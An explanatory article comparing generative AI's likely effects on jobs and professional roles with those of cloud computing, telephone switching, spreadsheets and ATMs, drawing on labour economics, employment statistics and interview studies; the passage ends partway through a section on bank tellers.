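# How the shift to AI compares with cloud computing and earlier technologies in its effects on jobs and roles

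## What is being compared, and how can a tool change a job without ending it?

Generative AI refers to AI models that produce text, code, images or other content on request. Its critics and its makers often say that it disrupts work more than earlier computing technologies did, namely the personal computer, the internet and cloud computing (renting computing power, storage or software over a network instead of owning and running it). People tend to conflate two parts of this claim. The first is about how many workers employers need, and in which occupations. The second is about what those workers do all day, what their colleagues expect of them and how they think of their profession.

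Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known proponent of the first half. In May 2025 he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Elon Musk has gone further. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* quotes his forecast that in a benign AI future "probably none of us will have a job". Amodei's position has since shifted. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his suggestion that cheaper work might expand the demand for it, along with his warning that AI moves faster than past technologies. By June he was again saying that lasting job loss was perhaps "an intrinsic property of the technology".

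Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, contrasts CEO Dario Amodei's warnings with an essay by Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics. McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment among the workers whose tasks people most often use Anthropic's model Claude to automate. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* drew a similar conclusion from labour-market data since the launch of ChatGPT, adding "for now". Others appeal to history. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes a view that AI is simply the fourth wave after personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. *Now's the Time* (2026) notes that people expected mainframes and personal computers to eliminate office work, but the machines reshaped it instead. Whether AI will follow that precedent is disputed.

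The second half of the claim has different proponents, mostly researchers who study software work. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that AI changed what gave practitioners a sense of authorship and pride, beyond any change in their tasks. *The Vibe-Automation of Automation* (2026) argues that generative AI destabilises an identity that computing professionals had built on writing algorithms they could fully control. Evidence of programmers' distress in 2026 does not show how system administrators felt when their employers moved servers off-site, so it does not yet provide a comparison with cloud computing.

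These waves of technology overlap, and most of their dates are approximate. Large organisations installed mainframes, central machines that many users shared, in the 1950s and 1960s. The first mass-market personal computers date from 1977, which *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses as its starting point. The internet reached the general public in the 1990s. Cloud computing spread from the later 2000s, along with forecasts that IT jobs would disappear. Generative AI reached a mass audience with ChatGPT in November 2022, so there are four years of evidence about it to compare with nearly fifty about the personal computer.

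### Reading a scan and being a radiologist

Much of the disagreement about jobs depends on whether people are discussing tasks, jobs or occupations. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a capability that a worker brings to tasks. Reading a chest X-ray is a task. A job is the bundle of tasks that one employed person does. A radiologist's job also includes checking a finding against the patient's history, deciding how urgent it is, telling the treating doctor and signing the report. An occupation is a group of similar jobs that official statistics count together, such as all radiologists.

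The remaining two terms are role and professional identity. A role is what colleagues expect of a person at work, including who decides what and who depends on whom. For example, a surgeon expects the radiologist to say whether there is a bleed and to take responsibility for that opinion. Professional identity is how people define themselves through their occupation, its skills and its values. A radiologist might take pride in being the doctor who notices what others miss in an image.

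Radiology became the standard example because of a forecast. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would plainly outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was largely right about the technology. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* counts over 700 radiology models cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, and notes that a 2017 model already detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 per cent over the decade, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. That year, Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly,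 had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnieEurope, *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*).

Radiology has grown partly because the job includes much more than reading scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. Law and insurance also protect the job, for reasons that have little to do with the nature of the work. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes and disputes the view of Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, that AI could already replace a great many radiologists. The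 case shows that an occupation can grow while machines learn its most conspicuous task, but it is a poor guide to occupations such as programming, where no rule requires a licensed person to sign off on the work.

Hinton went from a claim about reading scans to a claim about radiologists' jobs, and people usually misread AI exposure in the same way. Exposure is an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It is useful for sorting occupations before looking at what happened to them, which is how McCrory used a measure of this kind, but a high score does not by itself imply that employment will fall. Exposure also rarely extends to all of a job's tasks. McCrory found no job in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, for which Claude handles every task.

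### How automation removes work and how work returns

Economists have a fairly settled way of reasoning from tasks to employment. It begins with *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which argues that computers follow explicit rules. A task is "routine" if a programmer can write down every step, as with much of the calculating and recording that bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators once did. It is "nonroutine" if people can do it without being able to state the rules, and the paper's examples are driving through city traffic and deciphering the handwriting on a cheque. Computers replace people in routine tasks. They also make people more productive in many nonroutine ones, because cheap information improves a lawyer's research or a manager's decisions.

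To test this, Autor and colleagues combined official descriptions of what each occupation requires with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s onwards, American workers spent less effort on routine tasks and more on analysis and dealing with people. This shift was negligible in the 1960s, before computers had spread. It was concentrated in industries that computerised quickly and appeared at every level of education.

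Machines can now do both of the paper's nonroutine examples. As Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) explain in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, machine learning infers implicit rules from patterns in data and does not need a script. The boundary between routine and nonroutine work therefore no longer marks the limit of what machines can do. The underlying question is still whether a machine does a task in place of a person (automation) or makes the person more productive at a task they still do (augmentation). The answer for an occupation can change over time. Office machinery raised the demand for clerks in the nineteenth century, and computers later took over many clerical tasks.

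Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, turned this reasoning into a general account of demand for labour. They place all production tasks on a line from N − 1 to N. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do the rest. Automation raises I, which is the displacement effect. Technology also creates a need for new kinds of human work, and these new tasks raise N, which is the reinstatement effect. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of income is N − I.

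There is a third force, the productivity effect. Automation lowers costs, output grows, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines have not taken. What matters for workers as a whole is the wage bill:

wage bill = value added × labour's share

Automation always lowers labor's share of output, so total wages rise only if output grows enough to compensate. A mediocre machine can therefore do more harm than an excellent one, because if it is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces, it still displaces them but saves too little to expand output much. The model does not guarantee that reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers, will offset displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States, displacement had sped up and reinstatement had weakened over the three decades before they wrote.

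### A worked example

In a hypothetical occupation, 100 people spend half their hours drafting reports and half advising clients. A tool takes over the drafting, but checking and correcting its output takes people a fifth of the old drafting time. Drafting now takes the time of 10 people instead of 50, while advising still takes the time of 50. The tool has taken over half of the work but cut the labour needed for the same output by only 40 per cent. The need for review is one reason why exposure overstates the saving, and Esposito and Zhang also allow for it in their model.

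If output stays constant, 60 people remain. Jason Furman, a former head of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gives a real example with a larger cut. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's 35 did, a cut of about 70 per cent at constant output. He treats what a full staff might do with the same tools as a separate and more important question.

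For the invented occupation to employ 100 people again, output must rise to 100/60 of its old level, or by about 67 per cent. Whether buyers want that much more depends on how far the price falls and how strongly demand responds, which economists measure as the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1, a one per cent fall in price raises the quantity sold by about one per cent. Suppose first that wages are the only cost, the tool is free and competition passes the whole saving on to buyers, so the price falls by 40 per cent. The break-even elasticity is then exactly 1, because buyers spend the same total as before and all of it still goes on wages, which pays for the same 100 people if wage rates are unchanged.

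If the tool's fee absorbs half of the saving, the price falls by only 20 per cent and labour's share of each sale drops to three quarters. Total spending then has to rise by a third to keep employment from falling, and the break-even elasticity rises to about 2.3.

| Elasticity of demand | People employed if the price falls by 40% | People employed if the price falls by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
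| 0.5 | 77 | 67 |
| 1 | 100 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 129 | 84 |
| 2.3 | 194 | 100 |

The same arithmetic applies to Hinton's forecast. If software had taken over all image reading and left the other 64 per cent of the job unchanged, hospitals would have needed about 56 per cent more scans to keep the same number of radiologists. An increase of that size is plausible. Mousa reports that after American hospitals moved from film to digital images in the early 2000s, the use of imaging per insured patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. The change mainly reduced waiting times. The median report on an X-ray for a patient discharged from an emergency department took 76 hours before the change and 38 after it. Scanners were also getting faster in those years, so digitisation does not explain the whole increase. A radiologist who reads images remotely all day also has less other work to fall back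 on than the hospital staff in the 2012 study.

Where demand responds too weakly, new tasks would have to make up the difference. In the invented occupation, that means 40 posts if output stays flat, or 23 if the elasticity is 0.5 and the tool is free. Over long periods, new work has far exceeded this. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. The share is smaller over a single decade, with titles added during the 1980s accounting for 3.8 per cent of labour in 1990 and those added during the 1990s for 11.4 per cent in 2000. Spread evenly, that would be between four and eleven people in every hundred, but new work is concentrated in dense cities and skilled trades. It also tends to appear late in the statistics because much of it begins in young firms, whereas payroll data record cuts at established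 firms promptly.

Whether the tool automates or augments affects what is left for people to do, but not any of these headcounts. Software that drafts the reports and software that helps each person produce 67 per cent more of them both cut the labour per report by 40 per cent.

### Why a level headcount can hide a changed job

In the invented occupation, each person used to spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week drafting reports and 20 advising. With the tool, each spends about 7 hours checking drafts and 33 advising. That new week is the same whether 60 people are working or 100, so headcount doesn't measure how much the job has changed. If demand rises enough in response, the official count stays at 100, even though nobody drafts reports any more. If demand is flat, 40 people lose their jobs, and the work of the remaining 60 changes in the same way.

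Computerisation also changed the tasks within occupations. Autor and colleagues calculated that their model could explain 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. They attributed almost half of that effect to changes in tasks within occupations whose names stayed the same, which a count of people by occupation would not have shown.

In radiology, too, employment has grown while the work has changed. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, and one former emergency radiologist describes colleagues burning out under the volume. The role may also be shifting. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that even a very reliable system makes mistakes a human would not, so the radiologist has to evaluate its decisions. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) argues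 that AI differs from earlier equipment because CT and MRI scanners expanded what radiologists could see, while AI is beginning to do the interpretation, which had been the expert's job.

Researchers can test the first half of the claim about AI with employment figures and unemployment rates. To test the second half, they have to interview people or watch them work, and look for identity work. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026), following an earlier review, uses that term for the things people think, say and do to form, repair, revise or reject their sense of who they are.

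## What did cloud computing do to jobs in IT?

Cloud computing threatened the jobs of people who ran computers. A company that rents its computing no longer needs anyone to buy, house and repair the machines, and some observers concluded early on that it would hardly need an IT department. *The Disappearance of IT* (Carr, 2007), an excerpt from *The Big Switch*, compared computing with electricity, which factories once generated themselves and later bought from the grid. Carr wrote that in the long run the IT department was "unlikely to survive, at least in its familiar form", because business units and individual employees would control their own computing without technical specialists. Small companies had the strongest reasons to switch fully, while large ones had money tied up in equipment and would mix owned and rented computing for many years.

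Some IT managers agreed. CIO Insight's *Flipping the Big Switch* reports that David Bash, who ran IT at Nebraska Furniture Mart, thought only an idiot would deny that IT organisations were going to change. Dan Rainey, chief information officer of Ann Arbor, Michigan, already had a five-year plan to move the city's IT staff into consulting and managing suppliers.

Companies that sold cloud services forecast large job gains. Microsoft's press release *Cloud Computing to Create Millions of Jobs* (2012) reported research the company had commissioned from the market analysts IDC, who expected the cloud to create nearly 14 million new jobs worldwide by 2015. IDC expected organisations to save money on computing, earn more from new products, and spend part of the gain on hiring. This forecast doesn't contradict Carr's, because most of the hiring could happen outside IT, and a company could grow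 while its IT department shrank.

Nine months later, Microsoft (2012) released a second IDC paper it had sponsored, which forecast up to 7 million cloud-related jobs by 2015. The paper also reported that employers had failed to fill 1.7 million of these jobs, chiefly because applicants lacked training and certification, which Microsoft sells. IDC (2020) made a similar forecast for the software company Salesforce, estimating that the use of Salesforce's cloud services alone would create 4.2 million jobs between 2019 and 2024. IDC defended its numbers as reasonable in a world economy with over $200 trillion in business revenue, but effects of that size are too small to detect in global employment figures. These are vendors' forecasts, and no later count of jobs has confirmed them.

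IT staff themselves seemed fairly calm. In *How the Cloud Is*, a blog post for the research firm Current Analysis, DeCarlo reported a 2012 survey in which only 14 per cent of enterprises expected their role to shrink as they moved to the cloud. The threat looked greater in smaller businesses, which fits Carr's argument. DeCarlo gives no sample size, though, and the respondents were predicting their own future.

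### A system administrator's tasks, one by one

System administrators keep an organisation's servers and networks running. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* defined the job as installing, configuring and supporting networks, maintaining hardware and software, monitoring availability and handling security. Twenty years later, the Bureau's *Network and Computer Systems Administrators* lists much the same duties, although the tasks involved have changed.

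How much IT work moves to the cloud provider depends on which type of service the employer rents. With infrastructure as a service, the provider maintains the physical servers, storage and networking, and the employer's staff still run everything installed on them. With platform as a service, the provider also supplies an environment for building and running programs. With software as a service, the provider runs the finished application, such as email, and the employer only configures it.

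Rezaeian and Wynn (2021), in *The Impact of Cloud Computing on the IT Support Function*, followed these changes at an unnamed British university with over 8,000 staff and 25,000 students. They surveyed and then interviewed six managers in its IT division. The university began moving to the cloud in 2010 with Microsoft's Office 365. By 2021 it had moved, or was moving, eleven systems, and it kept three on its own premises, including a secure store for sensitive research data. This case fits Carr's forecast of a long mixed period well.

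Cloud providers took over most of the buying and installing of servers. An administrator who once ordered a machine, waited for delivery and bolted it into a rack can now request one online and have it within minutes. With software as a service, the administrator has nothing to build. But the university still ran two data centres of its own, so some of its staff still looked after hardware.

Cloud computing changed capacity planning but did not eliminate it. An organisation that owns its servers has to guess years ahead how much capacity its busiest day will need, buy enough machines for that day and leave many of them idle the rest of the time. If it rents servers, it can add capacity when demand rises. The university moved Moodle, its online learning system, to the cloud in 2020 and could expand it quickly when the pandemic sent teaching online, but someone still had to decide how much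 capacity was worth paying for.

With software as a service, the vendor installs updates and security fixes and includes the work in the price. On a rented server, the customer's administrator still installs them for the operating system. Where the vendor took over this work, the university's managers had to learn and follow the vendor's maintenance schedule, and sometimes they could not choose which version of an application people used.

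Backup needed less storage and fewer staff hours. But problems became harder to fix, because the university now depended on the supplier to act quickly and had no physical access to the machines if the supplier didn't. Keeping copies for longer than the supplier's standard period could cost extra.

Access control stayed and became more important. System administrators used to support email by maintaining servers, applications and databases. With Office 365, one manager explained, support mostly means giving the right people accounts and access, which the university's identity and access teams do. An organisation that keeps its data in its own building can concentrate on defending that building's network. Once the data are elsewhere, much of the protection comes from checking who is logging in. Some routine administration moved from the technical teams to "super users", experienced staff in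 other departments.

The cloud also brought tasks that few administrators had done before. The university's managers negotiated service levels with suppliers, checked which country would hold the data and assessed the risks before signing each contract. Somebody also has to monitor the bill, because a rented server costs money for every hour it runs, whereas an organisation that owns its servers settles most of the spending when it buys them. Customer and provider now share responsibility for security, and the contract has to state who handles which threat. Renting does not remove the risk, and Rezaeian and Wynn cite a 2021 cyberattack on the University of Hertfordshire that disrupted all of its IT systems, including cloud services such as Teams and Zoom.

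Much of this was a transfer of work between employers rather than automation. Someone still replaces failed disks, but that person now works for a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. The move also saved some labour, because providers run many identical machines and write software to manage them, so they need fewer people per server. Suppose a hundred universities each employ one person to run email servers, and a provider then does it for all of them with ten people. A survey of the universities would show a loss of a hundred jobs. A national count would show a loss of ninety, or a hundred if the provider's ten work abroad. Neither count includes anyone the universities hired to manage accounts and contracts.

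### Operations as code: DevOps, site reliability engineering and the cloud architect

Cloud providers let customers control servers through software. An administrator can write a file that describes the servers, network rules and permissions an application needs, and a tool creates them, so nobody has to set up each machine by hand. The same file can produce one server or fifty, and colleagues can review changes to it as they would any other code. This made administration much more like programming. It also let programmers set up machines themselves instead of waiting for another department to provide them.

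That mattered because developers and administrators had long had conflicting goals. Developers wrote software and handed it to an operations team, which had to keep it running. Managers rewarded developers for new features and operations staff for stability, and since new releases often cause failures, operations staff had reason to slow them down. DevOps, a contraction of "development" and "operations", emerged in the late 2000s in response to this conflict. One team writes and runs the software, and automated testing lets it release small changes often, which makes faults easier to find and undo. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile of administrators, developers who specialise in DevOps are taking over some of the occupation's tasks.

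Google developed site reliability engineering to run its own services before it sold cloud computing to anyone else. Software engineers take charge of operations and automate the repetitive work. They also set a target for reliability and treat the permitted failures as a budget. A service that has to be available 99.9 per cent of the time, for example, may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Developers can keep releasing new features until those minutes are used up, and then the team concentrates on reliability. Developers and the engineers who run the service agree on the target in advance, instead of arguing over how fast to release software.

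Neither practice needed the public cloud to begin, but the cloud made both much easier for ordinary companies to adopt.

The cloud architect's job is more closely tied to renting, because renting creates choices that an organisation with its own server room never faced. Rezaeian and Wynn reproduce Amazon's list of seven ways to deal with an existing application. An organisation with an Oracle database, for example, can copy it unchanged onto a rented server, where its administrators continue to maintain it. It can move to a version that Amazon manages and hand over much of that maintenance. Or it can convert the data to one of Amazon's own database systems, which makes better use of the cloud but may make it harder to leave Amazon. The bill and the remaining staff's tasks depend on the option, and the architect's job is to choose between them.

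*Career in Cloud Computing* (2022) found 875 different titles among 10,161 advertisements with "cloud" in the job title, collected from the recruitment site Indeed between November 2021 and February 2022. Cloud engineer was the most common, with 705 advertisements, followed by cloud architect with 265 and cloud security engineer with 159. The study also used software to sort the text of the advertisements into skills. Communication ranked first, DevOps tools second and software development third. The study covers three months and only jobs with "cloud" in the title, so it can't show whether a job was new or an administrator's old job under a new name.

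### Counting administrators and developers

The United States had 237,980 system administrators in May 2003, before the cloud existed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By the mid-2010s it had 376,820, according to national figures that the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions published. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then estimated 325,930 in May 2022 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2023), 323,020 in May 2023, and 314,340 in May 2025 (*Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). The occupation has shrunk by about 17 per cent since the mid-2010s but is still a third larger than in 2003.

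Much of the earlier growth may have come before most employers moved anything to the cloud. Athens Technical College's *Networking Specialist*, a course description for prospective students, gives 339,500 administrators for 2008, without naming a source. It also forecasts 30 per cent growth by 2018 in a wider group that included database administrators.

Developers did far better, but how much better depends on whom one includes:

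| Occupation | May 2003 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System administrators | 237,980 | 314,340 | +32% |
| Software developers ("software engineers" in 2003) | 677,900 | 1,687,890 | +149% |
| Computer programmers | 431,640 | 92,230 | −79% |
| Developers and programmers together | 1,109,540 | 1,780,120 | +60% |
| Computer support specialists | 482,990 | 863,380 | +79% |

Counting only the second row, the United States went from fewer than three developers per administrator to more than five. With programmers included, the ratio rose only from 4.7 to 5.7. Four fifths of programmers' work is unlikely to have vanished while developers' work more than doubled, so many employers probably just stopped calling people programmers. The number of support specialists also grew. They help users when something doesn't work, and users still need that help after a server moves elsewhere.

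The same relabelling makes it hard to tell what the cloud did to administrators. The Bureau's list of occupations has no entry for cloud engineers or DevOps engineers, so an administrator who learns to write configuration files and gets a new title may be counted under a different occupation without changing employer. Some of the roughly 62,000 administrators who have disappeared from the count since the mid-2010s may have been promoted and others may have lost their jobs, but the totals don't distinguish between the two.

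The measurements also have problems. The occupation has had three official codes since 2003 because the whole classification was revised. The May 2025 estimates combine six rounds of surveys going back to November 2022, so a sudden change would show up slowly. They also leave out the self-employed, so replacing an administrator with a freelance contractor would look like a job cut.

Even perfect job counts would combine the cloud's effects with those of everything else that changed in those years. The Bureau attributes the decline it forecasts to DevOps and to companies that sell network management as a service, and adds that administrators are automating their own routine tasks. Demand for software also grew for many reasons unrelated to the cloud. To isolate the cloud's effect, researchers would have to compare similar employers that adopted it at different times, ideally for reasons unrelated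 to their hiring plans. Otherwise, when a company rents servers because it is growing, the cloud would appear to have caused its new jobs. Job advertisements are useful here because they often name the technologies an employer uses, which occupational statistics do not.

The Bureau was late to forecast a decline in administrator jobs. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that it had replaced a forecast of 2 per cent growth with one of a 3 per cent fall between 2023 and 2033. For 2024 to 2034, the Bureau expects a fall of 4 per cent, or 13,800 jobs. That is a small decline given predictions that employers would stop needing administrators. The Bureau also expects about 14,300 openings a year as people retire or leave the occupation, which is more than the total job loss it projects for the decade.

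Over the same ten years, O\*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* projects that the number of computer network architects, who design networks, will rise by 12 per cent, or 21,400 jobs. Their median pay was $130,390 in 2024, compared with $96,800 for administrators. The projected gain in design jobs exceeds the projected loss in maintenance jobs, but this only helps administrators who can move into design, where their older technical skills may count for less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that computing infrastructure providers and related services, the industry that runs data centres, will add 120,400 jobs by 2035, a rise of 25 per cent, partly because of AI. That total covers every job in the industry, so it does not show how many will be for administrators.

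### Inside IT departments

Employment counts also don't show how people's roles changed, so several studies have looked inside IT departments. *Exploring the impact of cloud computing on IT departments* (2015) examined one higher education institution and found that the cloud might become its main technology platform, but nobody had clearly defined what the IT department's purpose would then be or planned the transition. The researchers thought the cloud could free the department to take on a new role, but the department had not yet done so.

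At the university that Rezaeian and Wynn studied, the changes were further along. Managers described renamed teams, new cloud specialist jobs, and support staff who worked more closely together because email, telephony and file sharing were now part of one product. Email administrators had to learn Microsoft's cloud and security tools, and storage administrators trained on Amazon's. Microsoft often released new tools to users and support staff at the same time, so support staff might know no more about them than the users who called for help. Rezaeian and Wynn report that system administration roles had moved into other teams. They don't say how many people the division employed before and after the changes, or what happened to the people who had held the old posts.

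Saric and Hornnes (2020) found a similar change in Norway in *Implementing Cloud Computing*, a master's thesis at the University of Agder. They interviewed eleven senior managers in well-known public and private organisations. They concluded that the IT department now manages the provider, with responsibility for applications, resources, security and data, and works more closely with other departments to help them adapt. They drew on earlier research, including a 2018 article by Vithayathil, for the idea that IT departments must become more service-oriented to stay relevant. This outcome is less drastic than Carr's and resembles the plan that Ann Arbor's chief information officer had made more than a decade before.

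*Two Tales of Technology* (Khalil, Winkler and Xiao, 2017) examines the struggle over who would be in charge. Between December 2015 and April 2016, the researchers interviewed ten business managers and ten IT managers about large French organisations. They asked both groups the same questions to compare their "technological frames", the knowledge and expectations through which people interpret a technology. The researchers coded 19 mentions of benefits and 6 of threats by business managers, compared with 9 of benefits and 25 of threats by IT managers. All ten IT managers worried about security, compared with four of the business managers.

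Business and IT managers disagreed most about control. A department that wants new software can often subscribe to it online without asking IT, a practice known as shadow IT. Business managers treated this as normal and thought it gave them new power. IT managers mostly said that it was rare, or that company rules prevented it. One said that letting departments buy their own services would mean giving up the power to decide, and that IT would refuse for political reasons. Carr had predicted that business units would take control of computing, and they were trying to, but it is harder to tell whether they were succeeding. The interviewees came from different companies, so a business manager who called shadow IT common and an IT manager who called it rare could both have been right about their own employer.

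Some IT managers were worried about their own futures. One wondered whether "what I've been doing for the past 10 years is useless now". Khalil and colleagues suggest that such fears shaped what IT managers said about risk. One interviewee more or less confirmed this, saying that IT departments had invented a "security story" to justify moving more slowly. This was only one manager out of ten, though, and the attack on Hertfordshire shows that the security risks were real. The researchers recruited participants through a professional association and a university's alumni network, and they measured opinions, not job losses.

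Together, the British, Norwegian and French studies are based on interviews with 37 people, all managers or consultants. None were system administrators, whose tasks had moved.

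## What happened to workers in earlier waves of automation and computing?

What happened to telephone operators is better documented than what happened to system administrators. Economists have used US census records to follow thousands of operators before and after machines took over most of their work.

### Telephone operators

Early in the twentieth century, telephone callers asked for a number from an operator, who connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard at the local exchange. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, preferred to hire young women and hired no Black operators until after 1940. According to Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, operators made up about 2 per cent of the female workforce in 1920, and about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, so a much larger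 share of women held the job at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that share at about 14 per cent for white, American-born women born around 1900.

Connecting telephone calls by hand became more expensive as the network grew. Every existing subscriber might want to call each new one, so operators had more sockets to learn and more calls had to pass through several operators. In 1917, AT&T's engineers began recommending mechanical switching for large cities. Subscribers received telephones with a rotary dial, and each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until they reached the right line. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover, known as a cutover, took only a few minutes.

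Automatic telephone switches took over local calls. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and connected subscribers who had no dial. These tasks were more complex, and telephone companies wanted better-trained and more experienced women for them. The switches also created jobs for maintenance technicians, but those went mostly to men.

Mechanical switching spread slowly. It served 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and reached the last of them in 1978. Similar towns often converted years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in 1924, while Lowell, another manufacturing town ten miles away, converted in 1939. These differences in timing let Feigenbaum and Gross compare 261 smaller cities that converted by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. After a city converted, the number of young women working as operators immediately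 fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

National totals make the change look much milder:

| Operators in the telephone industry (thousands, rounded) | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, American-born women aged 16 to 25 | 52 | 92 | 108 | 42 |
| Everyone else | 21 | 42 | 74 | 110 |
| Total | 73 | 135 | 182 | 153 |

Between 1930 and 1940 the total number of operators fell by 16 per cent, but the number of young women fell by 61 per cent and the number of other operators rose by almost half. Some of the older operators in 1940 had been young operators in 1930. When so many people leave a job each year, an employer can shrink its workforce quickly by hiring fewer beginners. The Depression also discouraged hiring in that decade, so the comparison between cities is better evidence than the national trend.

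Feigenbaum and Gross then traced the women who were working as operators when the machines arrived. Women were hard to match from one census to the next because most changed their surname when they married, so the researchers used family trees that people had built on the genealogy site FamilySearch. They linked more than 27,000 operators to their census entries ten years later and compared these operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

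Ten years later, operators whose city had converted were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. That is a reduction of roughly a third, since most would have left the job anyway. Few moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to private switchboards in hotels and large firms. Women over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all, while the effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Among operators of all ages who were still working, the conversion pushed about one in ten into a lower-paying occupation. The pay estimates use each occupation's typical pay in 1940, so they would not include a woman who did the same kind of work for less money.

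A US Women's Bureau survey, published in 1933, covered 78 of these women in two cities a year after they lost their jobs as operators. The telephone company had taken back 18 of them, some at exchanges in other cities. Another 33 had found other jobs, including ten in shops, eight in offices and four in factories. Many had been unemployed for a time and earned less afterwards.

Young women who reached working age after a cutover did much better, with no measurable change in their employment rate. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share of typists and secretaries by 0.5. Women in their early twenties often went into office work, which paid about as well as operating a switchboard. Those aged 16 to 20 were more likely to become waitresses, and the typical pay of the occupations they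 entered was about 2 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as employers finding new uses for workers who had become easier to hire, which is the reinstatement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. Cheaper or quicker calls do not explain why there was other work for these workers. Telephone companies usually raised their rates when they converted to dialling, and Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. The evidence for their interpretation is indirect, because the census recorded occupations and industries but not tasks. The data are also too imprecise to rule out a 10 per cent fall in wages.

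The adjustment also depended on the local economy. In the cities the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after a cutover. Cities that relied on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also seem to have created fewer other jobs for young women.

### Bookkeeping clerks and the spreadsheet

Bookkeeping clerks once recorded transactions by hand, checked them against bank statements and compiled the results into tables. If one figure in a budget changed, someone had to recalculate every total that depended on it. Spreadsheet programs, which reached personal computers at the end of the 1970s, recalculated those totals instantly. Accounting software took over much of the recording and checking.

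The number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, a drop of nearly a third. But the clerks who remained earned more. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare them with stock and inventory clerks, who also spent much of their time on routine tasks that a computer could do, such as compiling inventories and computing prices. The two occupations went in opposite directions:

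| Occupation | Employed, 1980 | Employed, 2018 | Typical hourly pay, 1980 | Typical hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After adjusting for inflation, pay rose by 39 per cent for accounting clerks and fell by 13 per cent for inventory clerks. If there had been a measure of exposure to computers in 1980, like today's measures of AI exposure, it might have given both occupations similar scores. But computers left accounting clerks with solving problems and making decisions that required training, while inventory clerks still had to count, weigh and shelve stock.

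These averages describe whoever held the job in each year. A clerk who lost her job in 1995 does not appear in the 2018 figure, and the average would have risen if the lowest-paid clerks had left, even if nobody got a raise. So the pay figures cannot show whether the people who were clerks in 1980 benefited from computers. Feigenbaum and Gross could answer the same kind of question about telephone operators only because they tracked individuals.

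Accountants are a separate occupation, with more training and more responsibility for what the figures mean. People often say the spreadsheet created work for accountants as it took work from clerks. In this account, once a new version of a budget took seconds instead of days, managers asked for many more versions and needed people to interpret them. Demand for accountants could plausibly have grown this way, but the fall in the number of clerks isn't evidence for or against it. The employment figures for clerks also reflect every other change in office work over 38 years, not only the spreadsheet.

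### Bank tellers, cash machines and phones

American banks installed their first automated teller machines (ATMs) in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines dispensed cash and accepted deposits, two of tellers' most common tasks. Yet *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) shows that the number of tellers did not fall as the machines spread. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more, increasing the number of urban branches by 43 per cent.

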